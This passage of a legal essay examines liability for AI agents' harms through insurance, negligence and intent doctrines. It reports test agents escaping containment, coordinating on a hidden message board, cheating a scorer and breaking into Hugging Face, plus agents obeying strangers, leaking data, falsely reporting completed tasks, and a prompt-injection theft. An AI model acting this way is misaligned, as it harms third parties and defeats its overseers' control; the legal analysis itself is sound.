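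Insurers also lack the data to price these risks. A car insurer can learn a lot from ten years of claims, but AI agents change much faster than cars. Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks agents can complete by themselves is doubling roughly every four months, so even recent claims soon become a poor guide. They want insurers to share data on incidents and to base prices partly on tests of each agent. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) similarly proposes estimating losses from how an agent behaves, where the customer uses it and how much is at stake.

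One company already sells insurance on this basis. Fortune (2025) describes how the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company planned to have independent auditors try to make an agent leak data or act dangerously, and to set the price of cover by how safe the agent proved to be. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that cover in the billions is achievable by 2030, but its lead author, Trout, works for this company, so the prediction deserves some caution. Pricing cover by tested safety still addresses the right problem, because an insurer that can't tell a careful firm from a careless one has to charge both the same, and then the precaution in the example is no longer worth buying.

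An insurer also has a stronger reason than an ordinary auditor to test agents properly, because it pays when its assessment is wrong. It can use what it learns to refuse the most dangerous arrangements. For example, Leung and colleagues think that agents that can read untrusted content, see private data and send messages to outsiders need better controls before anyone insures them. The florist's agent that sent bank details to a thief had all three abilities. Trout and colleagues mention a "rule of two", under which an agent may have any two of these abilities but not all three. Making this rule a condition of cover might prevent many such thefts.

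Insurance can make people less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia tested for this in a 2004 study of road deaths in the American states between 1970 and 1998, when many states made car insurance compulsory. They used the introduction of these laws to separate the effect of insurance from other differences between states. They estimated that each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised road deaths by about 2%, and that laws limiting drivers' liability through no-fault insurance raised them by about 6%.

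The 2% figure is surprisingly large. If the newly insured drivers had been as dangerous as the average driver, they would have had to cause three times as many deaths after getting insurance to produce it. They were probably more dangerous than average to begin with, but the direction of the effect is still more convincing than its size.

Moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care, could be worse with AI agents than with cars. Insured drivers still have a reason to be careful because they can die in a crash, but a business whose agent deletes a stranger's records is in no physical danger. Deductibles, the part of each loss that customers pay themselves, would help, but a firm with few assets can't afford a large one. However, insurers can monitor agents more closely than drivers by requiring their logs and testing them again after each update.

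Some older evidence suggests that insurers can reduce accidents. American property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and its certificate later became a practical requirement for getting insurance. Trout and colleagues also say that workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after insurance for injured workers became compulsory. But machines and safety practices improved over the same period, so it is hard to know how much of the decline was due to insurers.

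### Making the agent itself pay

Some writers propose that the agent pay from its own money. The oldest model is the *peculium* of Roman law. A Roman slave could not own property, but the master could set aside a fund for the slave to trade with. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, explain that people who traded with the slave could sue the master. The master owed the whole debt if the slave had acted on the master's orders, but no more than the fund was worth if the debt came from the slave's own management of the fund.

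Ugo Pagallo proposed giving digital agents their own funds to limit their owners' liability. Suppose a florist gives its purchasing agent a fund of $20,000, and the agent orders $50,000 worth of roses. The wholesaler could collect the full price if the florist had told the agent to buy the roses, but only $20,000 if the agent had chosen them itself. That may be fair to a wholesaler who can check the size of the fund before accepting the order.

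It would be unfair to a rival shop whose order the agent cancelled, since that shop never agreed to deal with the agent. Roman law had a different rule for wrongs such as theft and damage, which required the master to compensate the victim or hand over the slave. Handing over software would not punish the florist, who could keep a copy, and it would do little to compensate the rival shop, which could probably have subscribed to the same program anyway.

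The European Parliament went further in its 2017 resolution, which asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in the long run, with responsibility for repairing the damage they cause. Victims could then sue the robot without having to work out which of several companies had been careless. Owners would know the most they could lose, which might encourage them to try new uses, just as limited liability encourages people to invest in companies.

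In 2017 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that people could use artificial persons to escape their own liabilities. In 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the European Parliament's idea of legal personhood for robots.

*Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) shows how such a shield works. A pedestrian run over by a New York cab sued Carlton, who had divided his taxi business among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. The state's highest court held that this was not enough to make him personally liable, and that it was up to the legislature to raise the minimum. If each AI agent were a legal person, an owner could divide a business among agents in the same way, without setting up companies.

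The Parliament had changed its mind by 2020, when it said that AI systems did not need legal personality. Mukherjee and Chang note that Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against granting AI systems that status.

Other proposals don't depend on legislatures. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that agents hold cryptocurrency and trade through smart contracts, which are programs on a shared digital ledger that release payment once agreed conditions are met. Because a new agent has no assets, it would build up a public score from its past work and use that as its stake. If it broke an agreement, its score would fall and others would be less willing to deal with it.

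A lower score doesn't compensate anyone, though, and an owner could replace a low-scoring agent with a new one. Xu accepts that software cannot feel shame, so the threat of a low score works only if the owner expects to lose business. A cash deposit would be better, but to make the precaution in the first example worthwhile, the firm would have to stake at least $40 million. Unlike insurance, this would tie up the whole sum all year, and a firm with assets of $1 million doesn't have it.

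Smart contracts also work better for an agent's customers than for strangers it harms. A program can check whether the agent delivered a file that a customer paid for, but it can't easily determine whether the agent was entitled to cancel another person's reservation. Somebody would have to decide that, and the person who lost the reservation would need a way to make a claim.

The agent's fund is money that its owner provided or could have kept. If the owner's liability is limited to the fund, victims bear any loss beyond it, and the owner has a reason to keep the fund small. If the owner remains liable for the rest, the fund is useful because victims can collect from it quickly, but the law could require such a deposit without making the agent a legal person.

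## Could anyone have foreseen or prevented what the agent did?

Many people harmed by an AI agent have to prove negligence, even if the defendant is well insured. Defendants often argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, but courts have never required that much foresight to find negligence.

### The kind of harm and the way it happened

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while two boys were playing there, causing an explosion that badly burned one of them. The House of Lords allowed the boy's claim because it was foreseeable that a lamp could burn a child, even though the explosion was not. A year later, the English Court of Appeal rejected a factory worker's claim in *Doughty v Turner*. A cover had slipped into a vat of molten liquid, and a chemical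 reaction that nobody then knew about threw the liquid over him. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident.

The two decisions are hard to reconcile. They differ mainly in how broadly the judges described the harm, and the same choice will decide many cases about agents. Hardly anyone would predict that a florist's purchasing agent would exploit a flaw in the wholesaler's website to cancel a rival's order. It is much easier to predict that an agent told to get roses might interfere with another buyer's order. Courts have good reason to prefer the broader description, because agents choose their own steps. If a claimant had to show that the defendant could have foreseen those steps, almost nobody would be liable.

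A defendant may also argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation. The House of Lords rejected a similar argument about human decisions in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970). Seven young offenders escaped at night from an island where officers were supposed to be guarding them, and damaged a yacht while getting away. The court held that the Home Office could be liable to the yacht's owner, even though the offenders had acted by choice, because the officers should have expected an escape by boat.

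Foreseeability alone does not make anyone liable. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a ball hit a woman in the road outside a cricket ground. Players had hit a ball that far only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords held that a reasonable club could ignore so small a risk. In a 1967 case about an oil spill in Sydney harbour, the Privy Council added that a reasonable person would not ignore even a small risk if removing it would cost nothing. A claimant therefore has to name a precaution and show that it was worth taking.

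### What the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce says about proof

The Taskforce's legal statement of July 2026 applies these rules to AI in England and Wales. CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that the draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous", meaning that its outputs are hard to predict from its inputs, its reasoning is opaque, and users have limited control over what it produces. These traits make negligence harder to prove. Unpredictability helps the defendant argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Because the reasoning is opaque, it is hard to tell which design or training decision was careless, and limited control makes it hard to say what a more careful user would have done.

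Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* says courts will often be able to apply the usual requirements of negligence easily, but will have more difficulty where the parties had no contract. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. That makes sense, since a user who cannot steer a system has fewer chances to be careless with it. But the claimant still has to show what the developer did wrong.

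5RB's *'Liability for AI Harms' Legal Statement published* mentions that the statement also covers liability for failing to use AI, which could affect how businesses have to supervise their agents. Nobody can read the logs of a hundred agents every day, so if a cheap automated monitor would have detected one of them deleting other people's files, a business without a monitor may have been careless.

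Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final statement covers non-delegable duties and material contribution in more detail than the draft. A person cannot escape a non-delegable duty by giving the work to somebody else. A hospital that owes such a duty to its patients could not avoid liability by letting an AI agent decide who needs urgent treatment. These duties usually depend on an existing relationship, so they would rarely help a stranger harmed by an agent.

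Material contribution is an alternative to the normal "but for" test of causation. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a worker became ill from dust that came partly from his employer's breach of duty and partly from a source that was nobody's fault. He won because the breach had contributed materially to the illness. The same reasoning might apply if agents from ten florists flooded a wholesaler's website with requests until it crashed, even though no single florist's agent could have crashed it. The doctrine adds little when one agent deletes one database, because the deletion happens in a single step and the normal test works well enough.

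### Seven hundred agents and a test they could not pass

The best-documented incident is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, published a technical report on it in August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same month and is based on six days that three outside researchers spent at OpenAI.

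OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a collection of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent was told which flaw to exploit in a particular program and that any other method would fail. It had to retrieve a piece of data to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another. Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not be used to reach the data. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the programs, and OpenAI found that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model.

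Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. While exploring a shared service for installing software, they discovered one another and turned the service into a message board. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. Most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The attacking agents used login credentials that Hugging Face's customers had left exposed online, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run their own code there and copy private data.

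OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents broke into another company. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the solutions to their tasks. METR infers that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make cheating look legitimate. The agents had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify them. OpenAI had not set up any such check.

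METR's account of the motive is less certain than its counts. The researchers had far more material than they could read, so they relied on AI agents to summarise it, and those agents made mistakes. The summarising agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The disagreement over the motive matters little for foreseeability, because on either account the agents in the attack were cheating on a test, and developers have known for years that models do this.

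### What OpenAI knew before July

This table, drawn from OpenAI's report, sets what the agents did beside what the company noticed at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Got onto the internet and used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face | Around this time, a team saw the message board and some forbidden internet access |
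| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, took the service offline and closed the routes they had found |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again by another route | OpenAI had restarted the tests on 7 July |
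| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | The next alert came on 19 July, and staff made the connection a day later |

OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of agents attacking someone without authorisation, and blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". If the harm has to be described that narrowly, it was probably unforeseeable. But under the reasoning in *Hughes*, it would be foreseeable if OpenAI could have expected its agents to leave the test and use other people's computers without permission. Its agents had done that in May, on the same platform. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the two events are connected, but foreseeability doesn't depend on a connection.

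A better defence is that the decision-makers did not know. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp in early July that the agents were communicating, or what that meant. Courts are usually unsympathetic to this argument, because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. A reasonable developer of hacking agents would also make sure that such a report reached someone who could stop the test.

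OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with cyberattacks, because a test with the filters on would have measured the filters more than the model. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its commercial coding agents, and without the second model that can review risky actions before they happen. Leaving out all three safeguards would be easier to defend if the remaining ones were strong, but the main one was an isolated environment that agents had already escaped from.

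Several precautions might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. California's rules of evidence generally prevent a claimant from using improvements made after an accident to prove carelessness. But OpenAI was already monitoring reasoning before July, mainly in its internal coding work rather than in research. A claimant could therefore argue that OpenAI had this precaution available and failed to use it where the danger was greatest.

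OpenAI could also have removed the tasks that no model had solved. These made up 22% of the collection but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Staff could have stopped the test on 27 June, or waited longer before restarting it in July.

Some evidence suggests that the agents' escape would have been hard to prevent. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found in early July, but the agents found a new way out within about a day of the restart. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This is a strong argument that no containment will hold forever, but a much weaker excuse for not monitoring it, especially when agents had already escaped.

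### Did the agents do what they were told?

These records contradict Andrew Ferguson's claim that audit trails have shown supposedly runaway systems to be following their instructions. The agents' instructions allowed only one named method, and METR found that the agents discussed this restriction at length and worked hard to get round it. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical. Of 533 agents active on the board before the attack, more than 90% joined in anyway. METR also describes one agent that refused because it considered the activity malicious, so the instructions were clear enough to understand.

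Ferguson could reply that the agents were still pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them, a passing score, and that OpenAI had told them to hack. But as KQED points out, the models were told to hack, not to break into another company's servers. Agents on the board also followed instructions from other agents, which no human had written, and OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate. The records fit Ferguson's conclusion, that people should answer for what agents do, better than they fit his reason for it.

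His claim also fails for PocketOS, where the agent's credentials allowed a deletion that the company's written rules forbade. Causation is much simpler there than at Hugging Face, because the agent could not have deleted live data without a credential that allowed it. If PocketOS sued the agent's developer, a court in most American states would reduce the damages to reflect PocketOS's share of the fault.

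Researchers had described similar failures two months earlier. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts, files and long-term memory. Twenty AI researchers then interacted with the agents for two weeks, often trying to make them misbehave. The paper presents eleven case studies. Some agents obeyed strangers or disclosed private information. One agent had no way to delete a single email containing a stranger's secret, so it disabled its whole local email setup. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when they had not. The team chose these cases because they were instructive, so the cases show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

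### Running the accident again

Investigators can sometimes replay an incident involving an AI agent to find out whether a precaution would have helped, which nobody can do after a driver hits a cyclist. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did this after an incident of its own.

In July 2026 the institute was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute describes replaying the scenario and telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would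 be harmful.

This result could help either side in a lawsuit. A claimant who argued that the tester should have told the model its target was real would probably lose on causation, because the warning would have made no difference. But a business that relied on such a warning to protect strangers would now struggle to call that reasonable care. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested, so the improvement may not fully carry over to real work.

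Other evidence is more favorable to written instructions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave agents the software from its commercial coding product, along with that product's standing instructions to stay within bounds. The agents' tendency to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level. Telling an agent to stay within bounds may work better than telling it a fact about its target, and the software around the model may also have contributed to the drop. Even so, a failure rate acceptable for one agent can be far too high for the tens of thousands OpenAI launched in July.

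Comparisons between models can also be evidence of what harm a careful deployer could have prevented. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security start-up Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If a deployer chose an agent with a poor record and the agent cheated at a stranger's expense, the stranger could argue that choosing a safer one was an obvious precaution.

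In most civil cases, the stranger would have to show that the safer agent would more likely than not have avoided the harm. The table is based on the assumption least favourable to the stranger, that the safer agent cheats only when the other agent would have cheated too. For example, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 80 of every 1,000 runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 41, so using Claude Fable 5.2 instead would have avoided at least 39 of the 80.

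| Agent the deployer chose | Safer agent | Least share of cheating avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (50.9%) | GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) | 49% |

The stranger easily passes the test in the first three rows, but the figure in the fourth is just under half, so the figures alone would not be enough in that case. This assumes that agents cheat as often at work as in Gray Swan's scenarios, which is doubtful. A court would also have to ask whether the safer agent could do the job at a reasonable price.

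Replays need the original model, which claimants rarely have. METR could not run the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI told METR that the company's own researchers could not either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation needs the models, complete records of what they did, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data. A florist who has lost an order would need a court's help to obtain any of these, and would have to ask before the developer retired the model.

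### Who should have known, and from when

A court judges care by what people could have known at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed after a hospital injected them with contaminated anaesthetic in 1947. The contaminant had seeped in through invisible cracks in the glass containers. Lord Denning wrote that the court "must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", and the hospital was not liable because doctors learned of the danger only after the accident.

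The BBC dates the Melbourne booking to April 2026, before the Hugging Face reports and the Australian government's notice about agents came out, and few ordinary users would have read *Agents of Chaos*. The best evidence against the user is still what he had seen his own agent do. Someone who gave an agent the same task today, after months of news about agents breaking rules, would find it much harder to claim that nobody could have expected what the agent did.

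But how much someone should have learned from published incidents depends on their role. An English judge held in *Stokes v GKN* (1968) that employers must keep reasonably up to date with what is known about dangers at work, and that an employer who knows more than average may have to take more precautions. If courts applied this to agents, they would expect most from developers, who see their models' failures first. A business that gives agents access to other people's systems should at least follow the well-known incidents. A private user probably needs to know only what the news and the product's warnings have made obvious.

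Using an agent is not in itself careless. Most tasks cause no harm to strangers, and some agents almost never cheat, even in tests designed to prompt cheating. For an agent that sorts recipes, a court could treat the remaining risk as small enough to ignore, like the risk from the cricket ball in *Bolton*. If the agent can delete a database or cancel a stranger's booking, limiting its permissions often takes only a few minutes, so ignoring even a small risk is hard to justify. The known incidents make this kind of harm foreseeable for agents with that sort of access and show which precautions were missing. They are much weaker evidence against a careful deployer whose agent finds a previously unknown flaw in someone else's system.

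### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Two lawsuits in San Francisco Superior Court may test some of these arguments. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed the earlier one on 29 September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing its agents to do so. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* adds the allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. LASST also relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted autonomously.

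LASST wants a court order against further hacking by OpenAI's agents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST may first have to show that it is entitled to sue, because the computer crime law gives that right to the owner or lessee of the computers or data, here mainly Hugging Face.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the second suit on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a condition that interferes with the public's rights. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards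 and obstructed the state's investigation.

The state says OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is true, OpenAI can hardly call the next such incident unforeseeable. It is less clear whether OpenAI could have foreseen the July break-in, because the complaint's opening pages do not say how many of these incidents came before it or how serious they were.

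*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the state has singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. In negligence law, it would be a weak defence that other labs have the same problem. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts would have warned them about. Few tugs carried working radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If every lab knows that its agents may escape, an escape is also easier to foresee.

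Bonta does not have to prove negligence, however. When California's courts held paint manufacturers liable in 2017 for the nuisance of lead paint in homes, they required proof that the companies had actually known of the danger when they promoted the paint. If the court applies a similar standard to OpenAI, the alerts in May and June will matter more than what a reasonable developer would have foreseen. The state is asking for changes to how OpenAI works, civil penalties, and the profits from its allegedly risky practices. No court has yet tested the allegations in either case. Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's agents broke into, is not a party to either, so neither case will decide what OpenAI owes it.

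## Whose intent counts when the law requires intent?

Negligence depends on what people should have expected, but many wrongs require intent or knowledge. These include fraud, theft, most hacking offences and several of the torts that compensate purely financial loss. Suppose a florist's AI agent gets into a rival shop's account at the wholesaler through a flaw in the website and cancels an order for roses that the florist had never heard of. The rival's negligence claim would probably fail because it lost only money. It could claim that the florist deliberately interfered with its contract, but it would have to prove that the florist knew about the contract and meant to disrupt it.

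The tool analogy doesn't help here because a burglar with a crowbar has the intent the law requires, whereas the florist only wanted roses and the agent chose to cancel the order. Sumsub (2026) reports that Ahmed Ghappour, a computer-law scholar at New York Law School, calls AI models "the company's tool". But he thinks that when nobody specifically directed the agent, the more interesting questions are about negligence and product liability, not criminal hacking law.

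### What each person intended

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main American law against hacking. One of its broadest offences applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization", or exceeds the access they have, and obtains information. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point out in *AI Gone Rogue* that Congress wrote the Act for human actors and that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. Johnson (2026) writes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that federal prosecutors must also be ready to show that the defendant knew at the time why the access was unauthorised.

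Suppose the florist's agent acted after its user, a shop assistant, asked it for 50 white roses by Friday. If the assistant had told the agent to break into the rival's account, a court would probably find the intent in that instruction, as Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) explains. For broad or vague requests, like the one for roses, the firm suggests that courts might ask whether unauthorised access was a foreseeable result. That would considerably weaken the statute's intent requirement, because people foresee many risks that they don't intend.

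The shop's owner deployed the agent with a login for the shop's own account, which suggests that the owner expected it to stay there. The developer may not know that the wholesaler exists. The developer intended to sell an agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle, which is useful for plenty of lawful work. Only the agent selected the rival's account, and a prosecutor can't charge software.

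One company may be developer, deployer and user at once, but that doesn't give it an intent that none of its staff had. Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic revealed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. Cohen and colleagues report that a configuration error had left some test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had no access. If Anthropic's staff also believed that the models had no access, they did not know that the models were entering anyone else's computers.

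Victims can also sue under the Act, but usually only if their losses reach $5,000 within a year. They have to show a violation, so they face the same problem with intent. The Act also expressly bars claims for negligently designed software.

### What Ohm and Weil warned about

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He said the reports on OpenAI's summer incidents "would read like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

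His substitution works because American companies can be guilty of their employees' crimes. If an employee commits a crime as part of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, the employee's intent counts as the company's. The Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction on this basis in 1909. The law doesn't recognise intent in software, so a company that lets AI agents hack is safer from this charge than one that asks its staff to.

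Ohm still saw a role for criminal law but warned that the need to prove intent could limit the hacking laws, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He thought that state tort law and the FTC's powers over unfair practices might work better. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he also suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to let people sue developers and deployers over agents' cyberattacks. Since the Act already lets victims sue, the amendment would help mainly if they no longer had to prove a human's intent. Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability for physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026).

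Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability for developers, warned that an agent's conduct might be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, partly agrees. He told Johnson that he would not look to the Act in its present form for these hacks.

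Weil is right about crimes that require intent, but some victims could still sue for negligence. The law is also not always flawed when an agent causes harm and nobody has committed a crime. An engineer who took every reasonable precaution to stop an agent from hacking doesn't deserve prison, just as nobody goes to prison when a well-maintained lorry loses a wheel. The gap in liability is much more serious when a company profits from conduct it could not lawfully ask its staff to carry out, or when a victim must prove intent to be compensated.

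### Amazon v. Perplexity

Intent is easier to prove when a company built the agent to do what the claimant complains of. Perplexity built its shopping agent, Comet, to use customers' Amazon accounts, and in March 2026 a federal court ordered it to stop, even though the customers had consented. Amazon alleges that Comet kept shopping after Amazon expressly withdrew permission and put up technical barriers.

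The order is on hold during an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal was still pending at the end of July, according to Alston & Bird. The ruling is preliminary and the appeals court could reject it, but for now a developer should assume that its agent needs permission from both the account holder and the website, at least once the website has objected.

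A website's objection also helps to prove knowledge. Once Amazon had told Perplexity to stop, Perplexity could hardly claim that it didn't know why Amazon considered the access unauthorised. The wholesaler could not have given the florist such a warning, because neither knew what the agent was about to do.

Congress could change whose permission matters. On 21 July, Senator Mark Warner introduced S. 5051 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), a bill that would let consumers' agents use a range of online platforms, including shopping and travel sites (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The bill would make it harder for a shop to turn away a customer's agent, but it is very unlikely to entitle the florist's agent to use a rival's account.

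### Recklessness and deliberate ignorance

Legislators could require recklessness instead of intent. In American criminal law, this usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Cohen and colleagues suggest that one clause of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers a person who "recklessly causes damage", might already apply to a company that switched off a hacking model's safeguards and left it a route to the internet. But the clause still requires the person to have accessed the computer intentionally and without authorisation, so recklessness is enough only for the damage.

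The cases they cite have the same limit. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed many computers. He wrote the program to break into computers, though he did not mean to crash them. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), Porsche deliberately sent out a software update that allegedly damaged customers' cars. OpenAI, by contrast, meant to keep its agents inside the test.

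If recklessness were enough for the access too, the case against OpenAI would be stronger but still uncertain. In a letter on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) accused the company of failing to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. Above the Law replies that removing safeguards is the normal way to test a model's hacking ability and that OpenAI tried to contain it, so the test lacked the hallmarks of criminal recklessness. That is convincing for a first test but less so after the agents' escape in May. However, recklessness requires actual awareness of the risk, and OpenAI says its leaders did not grasp what the early warnings meant. The awareness requirement could therefore give a company more protection if it handles warnings badly.

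Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a competitor's deep fryer and asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning that it had copied the fryer. The Supreme Court held that a person can be treated as knowing a fact if they believe it is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. This would cover a business that thinks its agent is probably hacking and turns off the logs to avoid finding out, but not one that simply never reads its logs.

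Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, would go further. He told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know what its agents might do, and that any repeat is at least "knowing". A developer running 10,000 agents, each with a 0.1% chance of breaking into a stranger's system, could expect about ten break-ins and be more than 99.9% sure of at least one.

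But carmakers are just as sure that some of their cars will kill people, and nobody says they intend those deaths. The American Law Institute's restatement of tort law treats a nearly certain result as intended, but would apply that rule only when the likely victim is a particular person or one of a small group. A developer's knowledge of the odds is therefore good evidence of recklessness, but weak evidence that the developer intended any particular break-in.

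### Acting through someone blameless

Criminal law has long dealt with people who get somebody innocent to commit their crimes. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse a bottle of poison for her baby and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, and the nurse's five-year-old son gave the baby a fatal dose. Lawyers call someone in the boy's position an innocent agent. The mother was guilty of murder, although she had never planned to use him. American federal law similarly punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if they did it themselves.

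This fits the case of an attacker who hides instructions in a web page so that the florist's agent sends customers' bank details to a thief. The attacker intended the theft, and neither the florist's good faith nor the software's lack of a mind gives the attacker a defence. It also fits the case of a user who orders a break-in, though a court could convict that user simply for using a program to commit the crime.

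The doctrine doesn't help when the agent chose the harmful act. The mother in *Michael* intended the death, although it came about in a way she didn't expect. Neither the florist nor the Melbourne man appears to have intended a wrong that the law could trace through the agent.

### Inferring intent from the design

Another approach is to ask what the programmer intended or knew. Singapore's Court of Appeal did this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2's trading program was set to quote ten bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate, if it ran short of market data. A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange then left the market nearly empty, and the exchange matched B2C2's offers with customers whose positions it was closing automatically. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that they were a mistake.

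For that argument to succeed, B2C2 had to have known about the mistake, but no human had watched the trades. The majority therefore asked what the programmer had known or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades. He had not set the price to exploit somebody's error, so the trades stood.

This reasoning depended on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. The programmer had chosen the price himself. Nobody at Anthropic or OpenClaw chose to cancel a stranger's reservation, so a test based on what they thought when they built the software would usually clear them. A product's design is better evidence of intent when the company built the disputed conduct into it, as Perplexity did with Comet. Merely training a model to be persistent is weak evidence that a company intended a burglary.

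Lord Mance, dissenting in *Quoine*, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the price. He concluded that the price was an obvious mistake. That test does not depend on how the program works, so it would be easier to apply to an AI agent.

### Ayres and Balkin's objective standard

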